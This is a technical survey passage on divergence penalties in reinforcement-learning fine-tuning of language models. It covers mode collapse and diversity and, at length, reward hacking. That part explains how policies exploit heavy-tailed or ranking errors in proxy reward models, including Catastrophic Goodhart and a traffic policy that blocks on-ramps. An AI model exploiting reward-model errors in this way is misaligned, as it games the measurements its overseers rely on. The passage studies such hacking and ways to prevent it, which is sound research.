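A developer can check how close a run came to the optimum by plotting log(π/π0) against reward for responses to one prompt. At the reverse KL optimum, the plot is a straight line with slope 1/β. A much shallower slope means that training stopped long before the penalty mattered, so step size and stopping time shaped the policy more than the divergence did. Wide scatter among responses with equal rewards probably comes from sampling noise and shared parameters. A plot that curves upward would suggest forward KL, which a developer can introduce unintentionally by using the k3 estimator in the loss.

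The theory is most useful when the gradient is correct, the reference stays fixed, the samples include the important responses, and training continues until the penalty balances the reward. Even then, a strong penalty makes the optimum easy to reach but leaves little difference between the smooth divergences. A weak penalty separates their optima, but training may never reach them.

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and the k3 estimator in the loss gave similar rewards at each level of KL divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed too close to the reference for the difference to matter. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy started much further from its target. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while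 k3 in the loss reduced it little.

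## Mode-seeking, coverage and diversity in experiments

Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than the models they started from. Many researchers blame the reverse KL penalty, which they call mode-seeking, and suggest using forward KL instead, which they call mass-covering. Both labels come from the statistical problem of fitting a distribution to a fixed target that it is too simple to match. They only partly apply to penalised fine-tuning, which is a different problem.

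### Where the labels come from

Suppose a target distribution consists of two equal normal curves, centred at −3 and 3 with standard deviation 1, and we approximate it with a single normal curve. The best fit under forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centred at 0 with a variance of 10. It covers both peaks, but its own peak lies where the target has almost no probability. The best fit under reverse KL covers only one peak. Its reverse KL is about log 2, or 0.69, because it is about twice as high as the target around that peak. The forward KL fit has a reverse KL of 0.94, mostly because of the probability it puts between the peaks.

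If the fitted distribution is flexible enough, minimising the divergence in either direction recovers both peaks, since each divergence is zero only at an exact match. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a simulation. A single normal curve behaved as the labels suggest, but a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome recovered both peaks in both directions.

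### The target of a penalised run

The target in fine-tuning is π*, the optimum under a reverse KL penalty. Its derivation earlier gave the identity

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on the policy, so the best policy is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*. Dymetman points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this holds within any restricted set of policies, including those that a given network can represent. Korbak, Perez and Buckley made a similar argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), with π0 as the prior and π* as the posterior.

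Training with a reverse KL penalty therefore also means matching a target distribution under reverse KL, and it can lose diversity in two ways. The network may be unable to match a broad target, as in the example with two peaks, or the target itself may be narrow.

GX-Chen and colleagues focus on narrow targets. The ratio of two responses' probabilities under π* equals their ratio under the reference times e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 10^43. In the running example, C becomes more probable than B once β falls below 0.91, and more probable than A once β falls below 0.67. The penalty weight thus determines whether a common, decent response is more probable than a rare, better one.

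A forward KL penalty has a different optimum, the inverse-shaped policy derived earlier. This is not the forward KL fit to π*, which a developer would find by supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the forward KL objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward. Setting the two gradients equal and solving for the target gives an expression that depends on the current policy, so the target changes during training. The penalty's optimum also need not be broad. With β = 1 in the running example, it concentrates on C and makes B less probable than it is under the reference.

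### Correct answers all earn the same

Verifiable rewards take only two values, which removes most of the difference between the penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under either KL penalty, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference. The same is true of every f-divergence over whole responses.

Let q be the probability that the reference answers correctly, and let s be the success rate of any policy. Under the reference, the policy's likelihood ratios average s/q on correct answers and (1 − s)/(1 − q) on wrong answers. Replacing each ratio with the average for its group leaves the success rate, and therefore the expected reward, unchanged. Because f is convex, this replacement cannot increase the divergence, and it reduces the divergence if f is strictly convex and the ratios differed within either group. The best policy, with success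 rate s, therefore multiplies the probability of every correct answer by s/q and of every wrong answer by (1 − s)/(1 − q).

Only s remains to be chosen. If f is smooth and both kinds of answer keep some probability, the optimal s satisfies

β[f′(s/q) − f′((1 − s)/(1 − q))] = 1.

Suppose the reference solves a problem 20 per cent of the time and the developer wants 60 per cent. These penalty weights all produce the same policy, in which each correct answer is three times as likely as before and each wrong answer half as likely:

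| Penalty | β needed |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.40 |
| Reverse KL | 0.56 |
| Hellinger | 0.60 |
| Forward KL | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.47 |

Jensen–Shannon needs a much larger β because its standard form has a quarter of the curvature of the others at x = 1.

The chi-squared penalty removes wrong answers completely once β is at or below q, while the other penalties in the table only approach complete removal as β shrinks. Without a penalty, all policies that are always correct are tied, including one that gives the same answer every time. Penalties that are not strictly convex, such as a cap on the likelihood ratio, can also leave ties.

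The proof also holds when GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. Yao and colleagues show that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are large, this division makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √s instead of s. The averaging step leaves s unchanged, so the best policy still has the same form.

The correct answers to a prompt all have the same reward, so choosing among them involves no risk. Risk attitude therefore cannot explain, at least at the optimum, why one penalty leaves more variety among those answers than another does.

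The optimum also cannot have a lower success rate than the reference, because the unchanged reference would then score higher on the training objective. Researchers often measure coverage by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At the optimum, pass@k is no lower than the reference's on any training prompt, for any k. If a trained model has a lower pass@k than the reference at large k, either training missed the optimum or the drop is on prompts outside the training set.

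GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as the natural result of solving the problem correctly, but they use a stricter standard of diversity, in which a target is diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. If the reference gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the optimum preserves that imbalance and fails their test, even though it makes the rarer answer more likely than it was under the reference.

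### Where the choice of penalty still matters

Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems, and the penalties divide success among problems differently. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem 1 per cent of the time and an easier one half the time. With a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.2, the optimal success rates are 0.60 and 0.99. A forward KL penalty at β = 0.29 gives the same average, 0.80, but the rates are 0.72 and 0.88. Average pass@4 is then 0.997 under forward KL and 0.987 under reverse KL. Risk attitude affects this average because forward KL gives more weight to rare successes. It changes how success is distributed across problems, but not the mix of correct answers to each one.

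The proof also assumes that the penalty applies to whole responses. Suppose the reference chooses between two openings with equal probability, and the first always leads to a correct answer while the second does so one time in five. The first opening then produces five times as many correct answers as the second. With β = 0.5 and a separate penalty at each of the two steps, reverse KL keeps this ratio at 5, chi-squared raises it to 8.8, and forward KL lowers it to 4.0. The values of unfinished responses are consistent with those of whole responses only under reverse KL, so it alone preserves the mix under both whole-response and per-step penalties.

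This result agrees with the mass-covering label, and most training code applies penalties token by token. The effect is modest even here, where one token matters a lot, and it should be smaller in long responses where no single token has much influence on the reward.

### Changing the reward to get a broader target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which keeps the penalty and changes the reward. In each batch, the algorithm looks at the responses whose reward is above a threshold and picks as an anchor, z, the one with the highest reference probability. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

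r(z) + β log(π0(z)/π0(y)).

Under reverse KL, this adjustment exactly cancels the reference's bias toward common answers, so all good responses have the same probability at the optimum. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and β = 0.1, the adjustment raises the rarer one's reward from 1 to 1.27.

With a forward KL penalty, the same adjustment overcorrects, and the rarer answer in this example would end with a probability of 0.84 and the common one with 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues also describe a variant that substitutes the anchor's reference probability in the penalty, which would give the two answers equal probability under forward KL.

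In the first test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B was asked for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded for any correctly formatted answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. Many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often. The ordinary runs collapsed further than their objective requires, since its optimum keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Their results therefore reflect the training process as well as the objective.

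A second test used Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended questions, with one reward model for training and another for evaluation. RLOO in the table is a method similar to GRPO.

| Method | Training reward | Evaluation reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
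| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the evaluation reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. The gains are fairly clear for MARA with forward KL and weaker with reverse KL, and semantic diversity did not recover under either. In a third test, on drug design, MARA found about 4 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules than a standard method at the lower of two score thresholds, but their structural diversity did not change consistently.

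*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes the reward, dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome. The expected value of this scaled reward is the sum of all outcomes' rewards, whatever the policy, so maximising it directly would achieve nothing. The method works if the algorithm treats the scaled reward as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The gradient is then the same as in supervised training on each outcome in proportion to its reward, which is forward KL matching to a reward-proportional target. The paper argues that a KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and can be used just to keep the policy near the reference.

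### A target the network cannot represent

The original meaning of mode-seeking does apply when a network cannot represent its target. Dymetman studies this case for rewards of 0 and 1. As β shrinks, π* approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference with wrong answers removed and the correct ones rescaled. A network that cannot represent the filtered model may still easily memorise one correct answer. When β is small, even a slight gain in accuracy counts far more than closeness to the reference, so the objective favours memorising.

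His illustration uses three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens are the same. The policy's choice of each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. To be reliably correct, the policy can copy each token from the one before, or begin and end every sequence with the same fixed token. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97 per cent on just one of them.

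The best forward KL fit to the filtered model keeps far more variety but is correct only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the reference. In this example, keeping that variety means giving up almost all of the possible improvement in accuracy. Dymetman also found that a policy able to represent the filtered model could still collapse at small β, because the early gradient pushed it towards a few sequences. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β reduced the problem.

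### Matching the filtered model with different divergences

Two groups brought f-divergences into the alignment of language models in 2023. Wang, Jiang and colleagues developed f-DPO, which extends DPO from reverse KL to other divergence penalties, partly because they expected reverse KL to reduce diversity. Go, Korbak and colleagues fixed a target distribution and then trained a policy to match it. Their algorithm, f-DPG, works with any f-divergence and is the basis of the most direct test of how α affects coverage.

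In that test, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used the filtered model as the target for every α. For a sampled answer, let p be its probability under the target. The algorithm replaces the reward with

(p/π)^(1 − α) − 1,

capped at 10. A wrong answer has p = 0 and always gets −1. At α = 0.25, a correct answer that the policy produces at a tenth of the target rate gets 4.6, while one that it produces at twice the target rate gets −0.4. At α = 0.999, both get almost exactly zero. The algorithm then distinguishes only between correct and wrong answers, as ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty does.

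DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. On 200 further problems, α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods and also improved pass@1 over the original model. Values of α at or above 0.995 matched the pass@1 of standard reinforcement learning, usually with better coverage. GRPO without a penalty scored well above the original model at pass@1, but the original model was ahead by pass@16.

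α cannot have changed the target here, because the target was the same in every run. If the network had matched it exactly, every α would have given the same policy. The differences must come from what the network could represent or from how training proceeded. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training as a way to separate these explanations, but leave the test to future work.

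The experiment also gives little evidence that a reverse KL penalty harms coverage. Most of the reinforcement-learning baselines had no penalty. When Kruszewski and colleagues added one to GRPO with β = 0.1, pass@1 improved and pass@256 hardly changed. They also counted the problems that the original model could solve and the trained model could not. There were three for α = 0.25 and for GRPO with the strong penalty, and many more for GRPO without one. The results come from one model and one task, and training at low α was unstable without the cap.

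### Forward KL as rehearsal

*The Choice of Divergence* reports some of the largest gains from forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. Its general objective subtracts a divergence penalty from the reward, but its main algorithm applies the two to different prompts. Before training, the original model answers each prompt eight times. Prompts that it nearly always solves go into a retention set, and the rest go into an exploration set. The model then trains only on the reward for the exploration set and only on the divergence for the retention set, where it uses stored correct answers from the original model.

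With forward KL, the retention loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those stored answers. The paper compares this to experience replay, in which a learner keeps training on old examples. The reverse KL baseline applies its penalty to responses that the policy generates during training. The two methods therefore differ in the divergence, the prompts and the source of the samples.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird dataset to write database queries. Spider is a second set of query problems that the model did not train on. "Greedy" is the accuracy of a single answer built from the most probable token at each step. All figures are percentages.

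| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL, rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon, rehearsal | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Reverse KL and forward KL perform almost equally on Bird. Forward KL does better on Spider, where forgetting matters more than fitting the training task, and its advantage is larger still when the same models answer mathematics questions. Their average pass@k on those questions was 61.0 with forward KL, 48.5 with reverse KL and 52.4 with GRPO without a penalty, compared with 60.4 for the original model. Surprisingly, reverse KL did worse than no penalty, although a penalty should keep the policy closer to the original model. Implementation details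 may matter more here than the shape of the divergence.

In a separate run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on mathematics reached an average pass@k of 70.4 with forward KL, 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon and 68.0 with reverse KL.

Other results in the paper also point to rehearsal. With Jensen–Shannon, coverage was highest when every prompt was in both the retention set and the exploration set. Pass@16 then reached 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, although greedy accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4. In another experiment, a model that could write queries in five styles mostly used one after GRPO with reverse KL, while forward KL preserved much more variety. At the optimum for a whole-response reverse KL penalty, correct answers in all five styles would keep their original proportions.

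The best evidence for an effect of the divergence itself comes from runs that kept the rehearsal method and varied α. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 to 82.5, 83.6 and 85.7 as α fell from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0 (the paper numbers α in the opposite direction). But changing α also changed the strength of rehearsal. The forward KL loss always pushes up the probability of a stored answer. The losses for the other values of α stop pushing once the answer is back at its original probability, and push only weakly if its probability has fallen very far. A reverse KL penalty on the same retention prompts would be a useful control, especially if all the runs had the same accuracy on new problems.

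### Forward KL without rehearsal

Yao and colleagues compared the two KL directions as actual penalties and got the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems with their corrected gradient, which charges each token for the later penalties it leads to. Using the k3 estimator for both directions, they measured these pass@16 percentages:

| Benchmark | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
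|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8 | 75.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.2 | 22.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 18.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.2 | 70.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6 | 53.1 |
| MinervaMath | 48.0 | 46.4 |

Reverse KL was better on five of the six benchmarks. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the policy more random than is useful for mathematics. Another likely reason is that their forward KL estimate uses only the policy's own responses, reweighted by π0/π, so it cannot restore a good answer that the policy has stopped producing. In *The Choice of Divergence*, by contrast, training kept reusing the stored answers.

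The result is not very stable. When Yao and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the penalty to correct its one-sided push, forward KL became better on MATH500 (75.2 against 68.3) and worse on AIME 2025 (10.5 against 19.9). Pass@16 rises with both accuracy and variety, so the table does not show which KL direction kept more distinct solutions.

### Collapse with both kinds of penalty

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reported that neither a KL nor a Jensen–Shannon penalty prevented collapse late in training. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with each penalty. Under all five methods, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. Their Jensen–Shannon method follows the one in *The Choice of Divergence*, which had preserved coverage well in that paper's experiments.

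They explain this in terms of strategies, which they define as groups of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together when the network is updated. In their data, these groups roughly matched recognisable solution methods. They prove that if one strategy's average reward exceeds the others' by a large enough margin relative to β, the optimum under either penalty puts nearly all its probability on that strategy.

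This seems to contradict the proof that correct answers keep their original mix, but the proof assumes that the policy can adjust every response separately. Suppose the reference uses two strategies equally often, one correct 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. Under that assumption, correct answers from the two strategies stay in the ratio 9 to 8. If the policy can only choose between strategies, their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of the better strategy by e^10, or about 22,000. A network whose updates move whole strategies together is closer to this second case. Its rewards then have more than two levels, so the divergence can affect the mix of strategies again, although a weak penalty of either kind still leads to concentration.

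Concentrating on the best strategy should not by itself reduce accuracy, since that strategy has the highest average reward. Huang, Xu and Li argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to perform well across many problems, and that training eventually takes it below that number. If so, the drop in accuracy means that training missed the optimum of the penalised objective or that the model failed to generalise, because any such optimum has an average reward at least as high as the reference's on the training prompts.

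Their remedy, Mesh Learning, uses hints and an extra loss term rather than a different divergence. Another language model writes several hints for each training problem, each suggesting a different method. The policy generates a separate group of responses for each hint, and the loss term stops one strategy from growing much faster than the others. Huang, Xu and Li report accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than strong baselines on Qwen models and up to 11.5 points higher on Phi models. The hints also give the model information that the baselines lacked, so these gains combine the effects of new ideas and of keeping strategies in balance.

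## Reward hacking and the tails of the reward distribution

Researchers who want varied answers often recommend forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties. Under these penalties, a rare response with a very high score can gain the most probability. Training then makes excellent answers more common if the score is right, but makes an error more common if it is wrong. The amount of reward hacking therefore depends on how much a penalty lets the probability of the highest-scoring responses grow and on how good those responses actually are.

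### How good the highest-scoring responses are

The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. For a given prompt, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on the response's proxy reward r. The errors therefore affect the policy's average true reward only through the average true reward of the reference policy's responses at each r. If this average keeps rising with r, putting more weight on high proxy rewards raises the true reward, but if it falls beyond some point, a penalty that favours rare high proxy rewards lowers it.

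*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the mildest case of reward hacking. If true reward and error are independent and Gaussian with variances v and w, each extra unit of proxy reward brings v/(v + w) units of true reward. With equal variances, a developer gets half the measured gain but never loses by optimising further.

But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true rewards, a response that scores 100 is almost certainly an ordinary one with an enormous error. Its expected true reward is therefore close to the average.

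Reward models make more mistakes on unfamiliar responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected responses from a policy during training and compared each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. A stronger "gold" reward model supplied the correct preference. The proxy reward model agreed with it 75.9 per cent of the time when every token was plausible given the proxy's training data, and 58.1 per cent of the time when at least one token was not. Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training went on. The test counts wrong preferences, so it does not measure how large the errors are.

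Under a reverse KL penalty, a modest error in the proxy reward can be enough to cause reward hacking. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns diffusion models, traces hacking to cases where the proxy ranks outputs wrongly. Suppose the reference policy produces two equally good outputs equally often, and the proxy overrates one by 0.5. At β = 0.1, the overrated output becomes e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

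### When the penalised score is finite

A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so the reward has a maximum. But there are so many responses that this maximum may be far above any reward a developer has seen. Treating rewards as unbounded shows which penalties would still restrain the policy.

The dual derived earlier shows that the best score is finite exactly when E_π0[f*((r − λ)/β)] is finite for some λ. For α above 1, f* grows like the power α/(α − 1) of reward, so the upper tail of the reward must have a finite moment of that order. This is the second moment for chi-squared and the third for α = 1.5. For reverse KL, E_π0[exp(r/β)] must be finite. For α below 1 and for Jensen–Shannon, f* becomes infinite at a finite reward, so rewards must have an upper bound.

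| Upper tail of reward under π0 | Chi-squared | α = 1.5 | Reverse KL | Hellinger, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Finite | Finite | Finite | Finite |
| Gaussian | Finite | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
| Exponential, P(r > t) = e^(−t) | Finite | Finite | Finite if β > 1 | Infinite |
| Log-normal | Finite | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Power law, P(r > t) = t^(−3) | Finite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
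| Power law, P(r > t) = t^(−1.5) | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The last column has a short direct proof. Under these penalties, the slope of f never exceeds some finite number L, which is 2 for Hellinger and 1 for forward KL. Consider a policy that gives one fixed response y with probability ε and otherwise copies the reference. All its likelihood ratios are at least 1 − ε, so f(x) is at most f(1 − ε) + L(x − 1 + ε). The ratios average 1, so the divergence is at most

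f(1 − ε) + Lε.

This bound does not depend on the reference probability of y. The expected reward rises by ε times the difference between r(y) and the mean reward. If we hold ε fixed and choose responses with higher and higher rewards, the gain grows without limit while the penalty stays below a fixed number.

The table shows the divergence when a policy moves 1 per cent of its probability to a single response.

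| Reference probability of the response | Chi-squared | Reverse KL | Hellinger | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| One in a million | 50 | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| One in a trillion | 50 million | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The chi-squared penalty for moving probability onto a response grows in proportion to the response's rarity, the reverse KL penalty grows with the logarithm of rarity, and the other two penalties level off. With a forward KL penalty at β = 1, the move is worthwhile for any response that scores about 1 above the mean, even if the reference policy would produce it once in a trillion attempts.

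These figures are for penalties on whole responses. A token-level forward KL penalty applies at each token of the extreme response, so the total grows with length, much as reverse KL does. The exception is a response that is rare because of one very unlikely token.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves an extreme version of it for reverse KL. A distribution is heavy-tailed here if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. The first theorem is that if the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

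The proof uses a policy that gives all rewards above t a total probability of c/t, for a constant c, and then lets t grow. For example, suppose the original reward distribution is the power law P(r > t) = t^(−3) for t above 1, which has a mean of 1.5. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy obtains a reward above 1,000 one time in a hundred. Its average reward rises by about 15, and its KL divergence is 0.15. With t = one million, the average reward still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003, while the halved chi-squared divergence rises from 50,000 to 50 million.

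A second theorem covers light-tailed rewards, for which a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a precise version for Gaussian rewards, in which no policy at KL divergence K can raise the average by more than √(2K) standard deviations. If the power law above describes the proxy and the true reward is Gaussian, a policy with a KL of 0.0003 can therefore gain 15 units of proxy reward but at most 0.024 standard deviations of true reward. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where the response fully determines the reward.

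Neither theorem assumes that errors are independent of true reward. A more hopeful one does. If both are light-tailed and independent, and true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward at the reverse KL optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. The closed form shows why. The weight e^((true + error)/β) splits into e^(true/β) and e^(error/β), and with independence the second factor cancels from the distribution of true reward. The policy is as good as if the developer had trained on the true reward at the same β, although it moves further from the reference. (The tails must be lighter than every exponential, as a Gaussian's are, or there is no finite optimum at small β.)

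A chi-squared penalty can do something similar when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the independent error follows the same power law. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 2, the best policy has an average true reward of 0.625, the same as it would without errors. With a reverse KL penalty, the objective has no finite optimum, and policies can score ever higher while their average true reward stays at 0.5.

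Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and errors occur only in responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. The errors are Gaussian and average zero, but extreme scores come almost entirely from these responses, so the expected true reward cannot rise much above 1, however high the score.

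They also measured two reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores of random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but samples of this size contain little information about responses with probabilities of one in a billion.

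To look further into the tail, they searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02. The reverse KL would be 13.35 nats, while the forward KL over whole responses would be only 0.01. At β = 1, the change would therefore improve the objective under a forward KL penalty but make it much worse under a reverse KL penalty.

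Training need not end in catastrophe even where the theorem applies. Kwa and colleagues point out that policies with low KL and high but useless scores are one of many kinds of good solution to the training objective, and that training dynamics determine which kind a run reaches. Their better-supported conclusion is that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

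*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a Rényi divergence of order above 1 instead. A limit on this divergence is equivalent to a limit on the α-divergence of the same order, so the optimal ratio is again a power of reward that drops to zero at low rewards. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence prevents unlimited score inflation for a broad class of reward tails, including some heavier than exponential. A penalty does not give the same guarantee, because the Rényi divergence grows only with the logarithm of the α-divergence and a sufficiently heavy tail can outweigh it.

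### Chi-squared preference optimization

Heavy tails are not the only reason to prefer chi-squared. It also matches the way developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy, which is on responses from the reference policy. Let s² be the mean squared error on those responses, and D the halved chi-squared divergence of a policy from the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the policy is at most

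s√(1 + 2D) ≤ s + βD + s²/(2β).

With the penalty βD subtracted, any policy's proxy score can exceed its true reward by at most s + s²/(2β). A reverse KL penalty gives no such limit. If the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 20 and makes no other errors, s is 0.02. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of 13.8, so at β = 1 the penalty is smaller than the 20 the policy gains from the error.

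Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method on this argument. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO represents the reward of a response as β log(π/π0), χPO uses

β(π/π0 + log(π/π0)),

which comes from a penalty equal to halved chi-squared plus reverse KL. The KL term ensures that no response loses all its probability, which the formula requires, and the chi-squared term limits increases. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no response can gain more than a factor of about 11, compared with up to 22,000 under reverse KL.

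The main theorem bounds how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any chosen comparison policy. With n preference pairs, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the comparison policy's unhalved chi-squared divergence from the reference. With enough pairs, the trained policy therefore does at least nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO's guarantee instead depends on the worst-covered policy it could have learned.

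The theorem assumes that the network can represent the penalised optimum and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Its constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities the developer does not know. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also prove that no method can give the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic.

An example from their paper has a safe response with probability 1/2 and true reward 1/2. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one worth 1 and the other 0, and all remaining responses are worth 0. A set of n comparisons may well contain neither rare response, so the reward model can mistake the bad one for the good one. Suppose this happens with n = 100. Choosing the β that gives each penalty its highest true reward removes the differences in strength:

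| Penalty | Best β | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | – | 0.255 |
| Forward KL | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Chi-squared | 0.255 | 0.49 |

Always giving the safe response would earn 0.5. All four penalties improve on the reference, but with forward KL the policy can move towards the safe response only by also giving a lot of probability to the bad one.

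The experiments used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise posts from Reddit, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. These are the win rates in per cent:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
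| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO tolerates a small β and long training much better. But its best result is no better than DPO's within the margin of error, and the mixed penalty is stronger than reverse KL at any given β. The results show that χPO is easier to tune. They do not show that it produces a better model than a well-tuned DPO.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

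*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives the chi-squared penalty from a definition of reward hacking. In the paper, a proxy is a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, such as the reference policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times. But a policy that maximises average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while other cars wait indefinitely.

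Let ρ be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Their theorem is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ,

where χ² is the full chi-squared divergence, without the factor of one half. To prove it, split the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much a policy can gain from the remainder.

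For a single choice of response, the closed form gives a stronger result. As long as the halved chi-squared penalty removes no response, the ratio is linear in proxy reward, and the true reward rises by exactly the covariance of the two rewards divided by β. Any positive correlation therefore improves the true reward. In the running example, suppose C is an exploit with a true value of −1. The correlation is still 0.40, and the reference's true reward is 0.080. At β = 1, chi-squared raises it to 0.130 and reverse KL lowers it to 0.033. The correlation must hold among responses to the same prompt, because a reward model that only gives easier prompts higher scores does not help choose between answers.

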